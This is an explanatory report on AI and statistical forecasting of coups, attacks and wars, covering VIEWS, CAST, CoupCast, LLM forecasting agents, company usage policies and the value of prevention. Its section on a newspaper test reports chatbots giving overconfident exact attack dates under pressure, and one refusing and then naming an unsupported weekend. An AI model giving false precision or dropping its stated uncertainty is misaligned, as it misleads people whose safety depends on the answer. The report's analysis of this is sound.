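# Should AI systems forecast attacks, coups and other violent events?

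## Forecasts, warnings and the AI systems that make them

Political violence is war, armed attack, coup, terrorism, assassination or mass killing with a political aim. Scholars have gathered statistics on it since the 1960s, partly in the hope of predicting it. In 1994 the CIA set up a panel of university researchers, the Political Instability Task Force, to advise the US government on which states were close to failure (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024, *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*). Two kinds of AI system now make forecasts. Statistical models estimate risk for nearly every country in the world from records of past violence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can read the news and give a probability for almost any question about the future, including where people may soon be killed. People disagree about whether AI systems should answer such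 questions and who should see the answers.

### A coup within six months

A typical question is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2025), which covered the six months from April 2025. The 69 participants' last combined forecast put the chance at 28 percent. In October, Madagascar's president fled and an elite army unit took power, so the question resolved as yes.

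That 28 percent is a forecast, meaning a probability for a defined event in a defined place and period. The probability depends on how the event is defined. Under RAND's rules, a popular uprising did not count as a coup, but a "self-coup" did, such as a government losing a fair election and refusing to leave. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, political scientists whose list of coups many forecasters use, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A president who ignored a lost election would count under RAND's rules but would not appear on Powell and Thyne's list, because nobody tried to unseat the sitting executive.

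A warning is a forecast or threat assessment delivered to someone who is meant to act on it. For example, the 28 percent forecast on RAND's website would become a warning if someone sent it to an embassy in a cable with advice to send families home.

Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often an event of this kind happens in general. RAND's background note lists nine coups in seven African countries between 2020 and 2023. They fell in six of the ten half-years from 2020 to 2024, so the base rate for a coup somewhere in Africa within six months was about 60 percent. For a single country, it was nine coups in 540 half-years (54 countries times ten half-years), or 1.7 percent. Both figures would be lower if the count started in 2010, because coups were rarer in the 2010s.

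### Scoring a forecast

People cannot judge from one coup whether 28 percent was a good answer, because events with a 28 percent chance do happen. They can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen across many forecasts. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, explained in an article on coup risk that ten countries with a 10 percent risk each should have one coup attempt among them on average.

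The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. For the RAND crowd on this one question it comes to

(0.28 − 1)² = 0.52

and without the coup it would have been 0.28², or 0.08. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

The score also rewards honesty. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the general proof. For a single question, if a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster's choice of *q* affects only the first term, which is zero only when *q* = *p*, so stating a higher or lower number than *p* makes the expected score worse.

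A good score on rare events can mean very little. A program that gave every African country a 1.7 percent chance of a coup in every half-year from 2020 to 2024 would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.016, but it would have given no information about where the next coup would happen. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of language models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, compares each score with the score that the base rate alone would get.

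People who have to act on forecasts tend to think in terms of alarms instead. Suppose an office flags ten African countries as at risk of a coup in the next six months, and two coups follow, one of them in a flagged country. Precision, the share of alarms followed by the event, is one in ten. Recall, the share of events preceded by an alarm, is one in two. The office could raise recall to 100 percent by flagging all 54 countries, but precision would then fall below 4 percent. The owners of any alarm system make a similar trade-off when they choose the probability at which the alarm goes off.

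### Attempts, successes, present threats and named people

The probability of a coup depends heavily on whether the question covers conspiracies, attempts or only successes. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. About 54 percent of attempts succeeded, so the forecast probability of an attempt should be nearly twice that of a success, and a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the risk. Andreas Beger and Michael Ward, whose forecasts appeared in Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (2017), modelled successful coups (such as Thailand's in 2014) and failed ones (such as Turkey's in 2016) separately, then combined them into a single risk of an attempt.

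A threat assessment is a judgement that some group now has the intent and the means to attack, based on evidence such as intercepted calls or troops moving at an odd hour. The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies show how this differs from a forecast. An assessment that officers are plotting a coup may be correct even if the police arrest them before any coup takes place.

This report does not cover estimates of whether a named person will commit a crime, such as those some police forces and parole boards try to make. Making them is a different activity with its own evidence and law.

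### How statistical systems reach a number

A statistical system starts from a large table. Each row describes a place in a given month, and the last column records whether violence followed. An algorithm searches the other columns for combinations of values that tended to come before violence. The operators then apply these patterns to this month's rows, where the last column is still blank.

Four public systems work this way. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System. Economists in Barcelona and Cambridge run conflictforecast.org. ACLED, an organisation that logs violent events around the world, runs CAST, its Conflict Alert System. CoupCast began at One Earth Future, an American non-profit.

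| System | What it estimates | Where | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Deaths in conflicts that involve a state; probability that deaths pass set thresholds | Countries worldwide; 55 km squares in Africa and the Middle East | 1 to 36 months |
| conflictforecast.org | Probability of any battle death; probability of armed conflict; deaths per head | More than 170 countries; about 65,000 squares of 55 km (any death only) | 3 and 12 months; squares 12 months only |
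| CAST | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians | Provinces, countries, the world | Six periods of four weeks |
| CoupCast | Probability that a coup overthrows the leader | Each national leader | Month by month |

*Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps behind conflictforecast.org in detail. Each month the researchers combine new death records from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which run at most a month behind events, with more than six million news items going back to 1989, over half of them from the BBC's monitoring service. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of the news into 15 topics according to which words appear together, without any input on which topics matter for war. The result is the share of news on each topic, such as the economy or fighting, for every country and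 month. The weight of old news shrinks by a fifth each month.

The model uses these shares along with the country's population, the number of months since the last battle death, and the deaths per head over periods ranging from the past six months to the past ten years. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were any deaths in the past year or whether there is much conflict news, and is built from a random part of the data. The team trains the model on all the data up to a given month, forecasts the next three or twelve months, and repeats this a month later with the new data. It counts a month as "armed conflict" if there are at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants, which is 25 deaths in a country of 50 million.

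Past violence predicts future violence so well that a random forest model given data on it makes little use of the news. That is a drawback in a country that has been at peace for decades, where the record of deaths doesn't help predict new violence. Mueller and colleagues therefore publish a second version that uses only news topics and population, and its forecasts change much more when the headlines change. Neither version covers the invasion of one country by another.

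VIEWS has published monthly forecasts since July 2018. At first they covered only whether violence would occur, but by 2022, when the team published *Forecasting fatalities in armed conflict*, it was predicting the number of deaths. The model uses data on past violence, climate, geography, political institutions, and social and economic conditions. In December 2025 PRIO published the model's estimates for 2026, including 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan. The Sudan estimate was more than double the figure from a month earlier. These estimates are averages over many possible futures. The one for Ukraine includes the chance that the war ends during the year, so it may fall between the outcomes that anyone expects. Håvard Hegre, who leads the team, called the figures "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties".

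Input variables such as "months since the last death" reflect a researcher's guess about what matters in the past. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes the VIEWS team's neural network, HydraNet, which learns patterns in space and time from the raw record of violence without such variables.

CAST forecasts the expected number of events. For April 2025, ACLED (2025) forecast 14,267 events worldwide. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the inputs include recent violence in the province and its neighbours, peace agreements, infant mortality and the type of political institutions. The algorithm again uses decision trees, but builds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. ACLED then adjusts the provincial figures so that they add up to the national ones. It publishes new predictions every week, with high and low estimates based on the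 size of the model's past errors.

Of the four, only CoupCast addresses the opening question directly. *Predicting Regime Change* explains that it combined a random forest with a set of regression models, using data on economic conditions, election dates, how long the regime had lasted, and each leader's age and military background. The models had only about 600 past cases to learn from. REIGN, the project's dataset of leaders, contained more than 130,000 leader-months by April 2019, according to One Earth Future, so coups are very rare in the data. The estimates in One Earth Future's public files stop at August 2021, and the project moved to the University of Central Florida that December. Powell, who now directs it, planned a relaunch for spring 2025.

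The other three systems could miss a bloodless coup, because VIEWS and conflictforecast.org count deaths and CAST counts violent events. Even counts of killings can differ greatly between datasets. Murphy and colleagues report that for Mexico in 2021 ACLED counted 6,739 civilians killed and UCDP counted 28, because ACLED includes attacks by unnamed armed groups and UCDP does not. Models trained on these two datasets therefore predict different things, even if their builders call both conflict.

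### How a language model reaches a number

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts statistical forecasting with judgmental forecasting, where someone reads reports and reasons towards a probability. In its example, a firm wants to predict a property's value and has a decent model based on past prices. Then a newspaper reports that the building next door has begun to tilt. Anyone can see that this will lower the price, but the model has no variable for it. A statistical system like VIEWS would have similar trouble using news that a garrison refused orders last night, while a language model can take in the report directly.

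In the barest set-up a model receives the question and returns a probability from what it absorbed in training, with no access to news. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tested models in this way. The system that Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater does a good deal more:

1. Several copies of a language model, working as agents, receive the same question. Each decides for itself what to search for in the news, reads the results, and chooses its next search in light of them.
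2. Each agent writes out its reasoning and states a probability. The answers can lie far apart, because one agent missed a key report or fixed on the wrong base rate.
3. A supervisor agent reads all the reasoning, looks for points of disagreement, and runs further searches to settle them. It then gives one probability.
4. A statistical correction moves that probability away from 50 percent.

The team first simply asked a model to weigh the forecasts and merge them, but it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average. They created the supervisor's role in response.

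The last step corrects for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50 percent. In Alur and colleagues' illustration, a model gives 60 percent where 85 would be right. They use Platt scaling, which raises the odds to a power and can also multiply them by a constant. Squaring the odds turns 60 percent into 69 and 10 percent into 1.2. The correction matters a great deal for coups, because a forecast of 6 percent is three times too high when the true risk is 2 percent.

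Other designs vary the first step. *ForecastAgentSearch* (2026) keeps a pool of expert agents, with specialities such as a region, religion or economics, and picks a small group of them for each geopolitical question. The main advantage of all such systems is that they need no table, so the same program can forecast a coup, a ceasefire or an attack on a particular city, with any wording and deadline the user chooses. The four statistical systems forecast for areas no smaller than a province or a 55 km square, and for periods no shorter than about a month. A user can ask a language model about one building on one day, though the answer may not be reliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which presents another system of this kind, lists geopolitical forecasting among its sensitive uses and recommends caution and human oversight.

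### Who uses them

Governments and aid agencies are the main known users of the statistical systems. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders, lists the British, German and Canadian governments as using VIEWS for internal planning, among other things. The UN's Humanitarian Data Exchange recorded more than 5,500 downloads of VIEWS data in 2025. ESCWA, the UN commission for Western Asia, uses a VIEWS model for its conflict risk map. The World Food Programme (WFP) has a planning and resource allocation tool that predicts protests and riots as well as armed conflict, with Mueller as principal investigator. The evidence on who uses CAST is weaker. The world this wiki's *AI conflict prediction*, a machine-written digest of The Economist's coverage, lists UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry.

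Some published judgmental forecasts also come from AI systems. The think-tank RAND used its own AI forecasting system to assess the prospects of Iran's regime for The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026). The forecasting site Metaculus lets bots answer questions alongside people, and its settings for *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025) included bots in the published "community" figure of 30 percent.

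The VIEWS team reports that, because of political sensitivities, it rarely learns how governments use its forecasts and cannot tell what part they play in aid organisations' decisions. It names one exception, a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to write the forecasts into a protocol for releasing money before a food crisis. That mechanism had not yet launched when the team reported this in February 2026.

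## What AI models and company rules do now when asked

In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, asked four chatbots when the United States would attack Iran. It published their answers on 25 February, and the attack came three days later, on the date one of the chatbots had given. None of the companies behind these chatbots mentions forecasts of violence in its current usage policies.

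### Four chatbots and a date

At the time, American forces were gathering in the region. President Trump had given Tehran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal, and talks were due in Geneva on 26 February. The newspaper asked Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to consider all factors and "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran". It then pressed each to narrow its answer.

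| Chatbot | First answer | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February again, with more caveats |
| ChatGPT | 1 March | 3 March |
| Gemini | A sequence of diplomatic triggers, no clear date | Evening of 4 March to evening of 6 March |
| Claude | Refusal | Scenarios with a probability, then 7 or 8 March |

Grok predicted a limited US strike on 28 February if the Geneva talks failed. The newspaper repeated the test with a newer version of Grok that ran four agents at once. It gave the same date, after a caveat that nobody could be certain of the day even with full access to public reporting. It also listed events that could change the date, such as a stopgap deal or political resistance in Washington.

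ChatGPT relied heavily on Trump's deadline of 10 to 15 days, which fell between 1 and 6 March counting from 19 February. It first gave the date as 1 March, with a "danger window" ending on 6 March. After a much longer research run, it moved the date to 3 March, citing the US secretary of state's planned visit to Israel on 28 February, the withdrawal of embassy staff from Beirut, and reports that some US forces might not be in position until mid-March.

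Gemini at first listed what would have to happen before an attack: a written response from Iran, more diplomacy, and the end of Trump's deadline. In a later "deep research" run, it gave an "exact window" that also ended on 6 March. It predicted that the attack would "almost certainly" begin at night, when stealth bombers and cruise missiles are harder to see coming.

Claude was the only model to refuse in the first round. It replied that no one could know the day and that any specific date would be made up. When the newspaper pressed again, Claude still refused, adding that even the decision-makers did not know yet because their choices depended on events that had not happened. In a later document, it gave odds of 40 to 45 percent to its most likely scenario, a limited strike on nuclear and military sites followed by a pause and renewed diplomatic pressure. It identified early to mid-March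 as the period of highest risk. After one more prompt, it chose the weekend of 7 and 8 March.

### What the correct date is worth

The United States and Israel struck Iran on Saturday 28 February. The Jerusalem Post later reported that, within minutes, people online were claiming Grok had "predicted" the date. Republic World's *Did AI Really Predict the Date of a US–Israel Strike on Iran?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns xAI and the social network X, helped the claim spread by reacting to it.

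The match is weak evidence that Grok can forecast wars. Between them, the four chatbots named eight different days: 28 February, 1 March, and every day from 3 to 8 March. Suppose that an attack was certain to come in the fortnight from 26 February to 11 March and was equally likely on each day. The chance that at least one chatbot would name the right day was then

8 / 14 = 57 percent.

Grok's own chance of being right was 1 in 14, or 7 percent. That figure would apply if people had singled out Grok before the attack, but they singled it out afterwards because it had been right. If the attack had come on 3 March, the same posts could have been about ChatGPT.

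Both assumptions behind the 57 percent are rough. Nobody knew on 25 February that an attack would come within a fortnight, and if the chance of that was only one half, the chance of a hit falls to 29 percent. But the days were not equally likely, and the chatbots chose ones close to the talks and the deadline, when many people expected trouble. That would make a hit more likely than the simple calculation gives.

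Grok's reasoning was also less accurate than its date. Grok had presented the date as dependent on how the Geneva talks went, but an Israeli defence official told Reuters that the US and Israel had planned the operation for months and set the launch date weeks in advance. If so, the planners probably chose the date before the talks took place, although they could presumably still have called off the attack if the talks had succeeded. Grok had also described a limited US strike, whereas the attack was a joint operation with Israel.

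The Jerusalem Post reported no probabilities for the dates, so they cannot be given a Brier score. A proper test would need probabilities for many such questions, including ones about attacks that never happened.

### Narrower answers from the same facts

The newspaper concluded that the answers became more specific the harder it pushed, although nothing in the real world had become clearer. This describes Claude and Gemini well, but it fits Grok and ChatGPT less well because both gave a single date at the start. ChatGPT later changed to another date, while Grok kept its original one.

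A narrower answer is less likely to be right than the wider answer that contains it. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance of an attack between 1 and 14 March, spread evenly over the 14 days. The chance of an attack on 7 or 8 March would then be two fourteenths of 60 percent, or about 9 percent. When Claude went from "early to mid-March" to a particular weekend, its chance of being right would have fallen from 60 percent to about 9 percent, though a reader might have thought it was closing in on the answer. Only evidence about that weekend could have raised the 9 percent, and the newspaper's prompts contained none.

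Naming the most likely day is reasonable when someone asks for it, as long as the answer includes its probability. "Probably not on any given day, but if I have to pick one, 7 March, at about 5 percent" would have been an honest reply. Without the 5 percent, a reader may think the date is almost certain.

It is hard to say how much of the change came from pressure, because the test was not a controlled experiment. Gemini and ChatGPT gave their later answers after long research runs, which may have found public reports that the first runs missed. Grok's second answer came from a different version. The newspaper also published only one or two runs per chatbot, and a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on another day. To isolate the effect of pressure, someone would have to ask the same version the question many times, with and without the follow-up demands.

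### Refusing because of ignorance or because of harm

An AI model can decline to forecast an attack because the answer cannot be known (a refusal from ignorance) or because the answer could do damage, for example by helping an attacker or causing a panic (a refusal from harm). Claude's refusal was from ignorance, since every reason the newspaper reported was about the date being unknowable.

Forecasters who don't know what will happen have good reason not to name a day, but they can still give a probability. The 69 people in RAND's crowd did not know whether there would be a coup in Africa, and they expressed that uncertainty as a 28 percent probability. So Claude's move from refusing to giving scenarios was consistent with its stated reason. Its later choice of a weekend was inconsistent, because it had said that any specific date would be made up and had learned nothing since to change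 that.

A chatbot that refuses because a forecast could help an attacker would have to refuse more requests than one that refuses because it can't predict the event, since a good set of scenarios may be as dangerous as a date. Better accuracy removes ignorance as a reason to refuse, but it can strengthen the concern about harm, because true information can be dangerous. A company that wants its chatbot to refuse therefore needs to decide which reason applies. If the reason is ignorance, refusals should become rarer as the models improve.

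If the Israeli official's account is correct, Claude's stated reason also contained a mistake. Planners had already set the date when Claude replied that even decision-makers did not know it. Claude could not have seen the plans, so it was right that it did not know the date, but it had no grounds for claiming that nobody did.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the newspaper's test in its monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, classes the test as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because nobody had come to harm but such answers could plausibly lead to misinformation or escalation. Claude's replies did not mention this possible harm. An AI system generated the entry's text, and the OECD states that the monitor does not represent its views. The summary also gives the impression that several models refused at first,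 when only Claude did.

*Predict a date for ending the Iran war*, a later but undated page from the AI vendor Opper, shows AI models' yes-or-no votes on that request. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast both voted no. Part of Grok's explanation was that there was no ongoing Iran war "as of current knowledge", so it was probably answering from old training data without access to the news. These models again refused because they lacked information, but the yes-or-no format gave them little room to give a probability instead.

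Other systems, such as the Metaculus bots and RAND's, produce forecasts without being pressed, because people built or configured them to return probabilities. Whether a model answers therefore seems to depend on both the subject and how someone asks. However, a newspaper test and a vendor's page are weak evidence of how today's chatbots behave.

### What the usage policies cover

A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a company's products. The versions now in force are all newer than the Jerusalem Post test, except for Google's policy of December 2024 and its undated guidelines for Gemini:

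- OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026.
- Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.
- Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and a separate text on what the chatbot itself should avoid, Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*.
- SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August 2026. SpaceXSI is the current name of the company behind Grok, as SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* confirm.

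None of the company rules explicitly allows or forbids forecasts of wars, coups or attacks. Several general clauses could still apply, depending on what the forecast is about and who wants it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of five AI providers as of November 2025 and found that they varied substantially between providers in how strict and how specific they were.

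**Violence.** All four companies prohibit uses that promote or assist serious violence or terrorism, in varying words. An estimated 28 percent chance of a coup somewhere in Africa would hardly help a plotter. But a company could reasonably treat a forecast of which checkpoint will have the fewest guards on Friday night as assistance, because it could help someone plan an attack. The policies do not settle the many questions that fall between these two, such as whether a particular regiment would join a coup.

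**Surveillance and policing.** Anthropic prohibits "predictive policing" and "battlefield management" in a clause about targeting or tracking people without their consent. It states that the section containing this clause does not prohibit aggregated or anonymised analysis, provided that the analysis does not serve a prohibited purpose. A monthly estimate of coup risk for each country would therefore be allowed, but using an officer's calls and movements to work out whether he is likely to join a coup would not. Anthropic also prohibits using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, so a forecast of a terrorist attack could break the rules if it came with a list of suspects.

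OpenAI's equivalent rule is narrower in one way, because it prohibits predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime only when the prediction is "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". This leaves room for predictions that also use other evidence, though OpenAI's separate privacy rules would limit how someone could gather that evidence.

**Governments.** OpenAI requires its own review and approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. A newspaper can therefore ask ChatGPT when the United States will attack Iran, but a defence ministry would need permission to ask the same question for its planning. Anthropic can agree different limits by contract with some government customers. SpaceXSI prohibits espionage but does not explain in its policy whether that includes analysing public news about another country's army.

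**Automatic decisions and bets.** OpenAI does not allow customers to automate high-stakes actions in national security or migration without human review. An embassy could use ChatGPT to estimate the risk of an attack, but if an evacuation counts as such an action, a person would have to review the decision to order one. SpaceXSI has a similar rule against high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety. OpenAI also bans using its services for real-money gambling. That might cover asking ChatGPT when a strike will happen in order to bet on it at a site such as Polymarket, though the policy does not mention prediction markets.

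**False information.** The most relevant clause is in Google's guidelines for Gemini. Google wants Gemini to avoid incorrect information that puts people's physical safety at risk, such as "erroneous disaster alerts or inaccurate news about ongoing violence". A wrong forecast of an attack could do the same kind of damage, though it is neither of these. Gemini's forecast window opened on the evening of 4 March, so someone in Tehran who trusted it on 25 February would have thought they had a week to leave. The first explosions came on 28 February.

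This clause is harder to apply to a probability than to a definite prediction. A chatbot that gives an "exact window" for an attack is wrong if no attack comes in that window, but a forecast of a 30 percent chance this week is not incorrect just because the week passes without one. So the rule gives Google a reason to make Gemini state its uncertainty, but not to make it refuse.

The other companies' clauses on misinformation mostly concern deception. Anthropic prohibits creating deceptive or misleading information about events, and SpaceXSI prohibits misleading others about the use of AI. An honest forecast that turns out to be wrong would not obviously break either rule, but a fake one released to start a panic would probably break Anthropic's. Google says it may make exceptions to its policy for educational, documentary or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs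 the harm.

### How the models are meant to behave

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents about how their models should behave. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that people must never use OpenAI's models to facilitate violence, terrorism or mass surveillance, which is a reason to withhold some forecasts. It also says that ChatGPT users should have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", which is a reason to provide some. The chance of an air strike this week is safety-critical for a family in Tehran, but a chatbot's estimate of it is trustworthy only if such forecasts are accurate.

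The Model Spec separates hard rules, which users cannot change, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, while users can change tone or style with less explicit instructions. A forecast that does not help anyone commit violence seems to fall under the defaults. A user who insists on a single date is asking ChatGPT partly to change the format, which it can do, and partly to leave out its uncertainty, which is closer to a matter of truthfulness.

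OpenAI also wants its models to assume good intentions. For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should help without first demanding an ethical justification. The same approach would favour answering a stranger who asks about the risk of war. The company acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer. This matters little for most questions, but an estimate of when a city will come under attack could go to a resident or to someone planning to loot the city.

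OpenAI has revised the Model Spec three times since the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in December 2025 it added principles for users under 18. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Both August changes seem relevant to a prompt that assumes an attack will happen and that a chatbot can find out the day. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

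Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says the company generally prefers to develop good judgement in its models, because rules don't cover every situation. It also says that excessive caution has real downsides and that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". On this view, refusing outright to discuss the risk of a strike on Iran would need a justification, just as a harmful answer would.

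Askell and colleagues accept that judgement makes a model less predictable. They think clear rules work better when mistakes have severe consequences, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. The Jerusalem Post test gives some support for a rule on those grounds. Five weeks after Anthropic published the constitution, Claude refused to name a date, then chose a weekend after a few more prompts. It is not known how far the version the newspaper used had been trained on the document.

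A rule would have to be narrow to do more good than harm. Anthropic relaxed its broad prohibitions on lobbying and campaign material in 2025 because they also got in the way of policy research and political writing, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025). A rule against naming a day without a probability would have stopped Claude's answer of 7 or 8 March, while a rule against forecasting attacks at all would also have stopped its scenarios, which contained the only probability that the newspaper reported from any of the four chatbots.

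## The case for publishing forecasts openly

The argument for open publication has five steps:

1. Political violence does enormous damage.
2. Given time, governments can prevent some of it and people can escape some of it.
3. Forecasts give them time.
4. Governments often fail to warn the people who are most at risk.
5. Forecasts should therefore be public, so that anyone at risk can see them.

The case for publishing forecasts openly starts with the harm that war does, which few people dispute. The World Bank estimated that Syria's civil war cost the country $226 billion in lost output between 2011 and the end of 2016, excluding the cost of humanitarian aid.

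The first three steps are reasons to make forecasts, but not to publish them. For example, Mueller, Rauh and Ruggieri built the forecasting system in *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model* for the British foreign ministry's internal debates about which countries to prioritise. The ministry could use its forecasts to prevent a war without showing them to anyone else. So the case for publication depends mostly on the fourth step, that the people in danger would otherwise hear nothing.

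Conflictforecast.org has published its forecasts since July 2021. Mueller and colleagues say they aim to support prevention by "practitioners and research teams worldwide", help researchers study causes, and provide an overview of the news. They don't mention residents of threatened towns, who can also look up the forecast for their own 55 km square.

### When a forecast is worth acting on

A forecast is only useful if someone would do something different because of it. Suppose that acting costs *C*, that the violence would cause a loss of *L*, and that acting averts a share *e* of that loss. If the probability of violence is *p*, someone who does nothing expects to lose *pL*, and someone who acts expects to lose *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is the better choice when

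*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

Take a family deciding whether to leave a city for a month. Leaving costs them 1 (say, a month's income). Being in the city during an attack would cost them 50, and leaving averts 40 percent of that, because they could still lose their home and jobs. Their threshold is

1 / (0.4 × 50) = 5 percent.

If the probability of an attack is 10 percent, the family expects to lose 5 by staying and 4 by leaving. If it is 2 percent, they expect to lose 1 by staying and 1.6 by leaving. So they should sometimes leave even when an attack is unlikely, and should expect most of their departures to look unnecessary afterwards.

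The rule also gives the value of a forecast. Suppose the risk in an average month is 2 percent, so the family never leaves without a forecast. If a forecaster can identify the one month in ten when the risk is 10 percent, the family saves 1 by leaving that month, or 0.1 a month on average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose numbers stayed between 1 and 4 percent would save the family nothing.

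Other people in the same city have different thresholds. A neighbour who can stay with a sister in the countryside might lose only 0.2 by leaving, which gives a threshold of 1 percent. A shopkeeper who would have to abandon perishable stock might lose 5, which gives 25 percent. An official who sounds one alarm for the whole city has to pick a single threshold, which will be wrong for many people. This is a good reason to publish the probability and let people decide for themselves, if they understand it and it is roughly right.

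### What prevention could save

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) applies the same kind of rule to governments. In its example, a month of preventive action in one country costs $1 billion and an outbreak of conflict costs $100 billion. If one intervention in four works, the formula gives a threshold of 4 percent. Mueller and Rauh instead looked for the threshold that would have minimized total cost with their model's forecasts for 2005 to 2020, and found 4.7 percent. If only one intervention in twenty works, both methods give about 20 percent.

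At the lower cutoff, governments would have intervened in about 25 countries each month, and conflict would have broken out in 16 percent of those cases without intervention. Mueller and Rauh estimate a total saving of $13 trillion over the period, or $1 trillion with the less effective interventions.

These totals depend on the assumed cost of $100 billion per outbreak, which looks far too high for an average case. The model counts an outbreak whenever a country that was at peace has a month with even one death from armed conflict, and it assigns the same cost to each. Yet $100 billion is almost half the output Syria lost in six years of civil war. If the average outbreak cost $10 billion, an intervention in the flagged countries would avert 0.16 × 0.25 × $10 billion, or $0.4 billion, and would still cost $1 billion. The threshold would rise to 40 percent.

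A second set of estimates comes from a more detailed model in *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, an IMF working paper by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024). The model sorts countries into stages of risk and estimates how often they move between them. In a simplified version, a country at very low risk has a 97 percent chance of still being at that level three months later. A country with a lot of violence has to pass through stages of high risk, where it may well relapse, before it can return to very low risk. Preventing the first outbreak therefore also prevents some of the later ones.

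With these repeated wars included, each dollar spent on prevention returns between $26 and $75 in countries without recent violence. The return is as high as $103 in high-risk countries that have had violence recently, and $27 where violence is already intense. The World Bank's earlier figure of $16 was based partly on *How Much Is Prevention Worth?* (Mueller, 2017).

All of these returns come from simulations. The IMF paper assumes that policies are 10 percent effective at moving countries away from conflict, that governments can start them within three months, and that the basic cost is $3 per inhabitant per year. It values a life at $900,000 and the cost of each refugee at $100. The 10 percent figure has some independent support. When governments' budget balances improved by much more than the IMF had forecast, deaths from conflict fell by about 9 percent compared with similar countries.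 But the returns still illustrate what prevention could be worth, rather than savings that a government has already made.

The same group tried to separate the value of forecasting from the value of prevention in general. In *If You Only Have a Hammer*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) find that the gains from prevention depend critically on using forecasts systematically, and they estimate that doing so is worth more than 60 percent of GDP. These results also come from a model, though one fitted to data from many countries.

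Many governments remain unconvinced. The Igarapé Institute (2020), a Brazilian think-tank, reports that diplomats find it hard to justify spending on prevention when they cannot show taxpayers a tangible return. Published forecasts could help by estimating what would have happened without prevention. Mueller and Rauh have used their forecasts to compare countries where rivals agreed to share power and countries at similar risk where they did not. On average, the agreements reduced the occurrence of violence by 8 percent and its intensity by 18 percent. Such research gives governments a better estimate of *e*, and it is easier to check when the forecasts are public.

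None of these estimates includes what people save by fleeing in time, which is the saving that matters most to the fourth step of the argument.

### Could shared forecasts make war less likely?

Another argument for publishing forecasts is that it could prevent wars even if no government spends anything on prevention. The argument starts from a puzzle that *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out. War is costly, so two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, yet states still go to war.

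Suppose that states A and B both want a territory worth 100, that A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

Fearon found two mechanisms that can stop rational states from reaching such a deal. One is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate both. If A believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will demand at least 70, but if B thinks A's chance is only 50 percent, B will offer at most 60, and they may fight. A forecast that persuaded both that A's chance was 60 percent would make a deal possible again.

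The other mechanism is that states may be unable to commit themselves to keeping a deal. A forecast does little about that.

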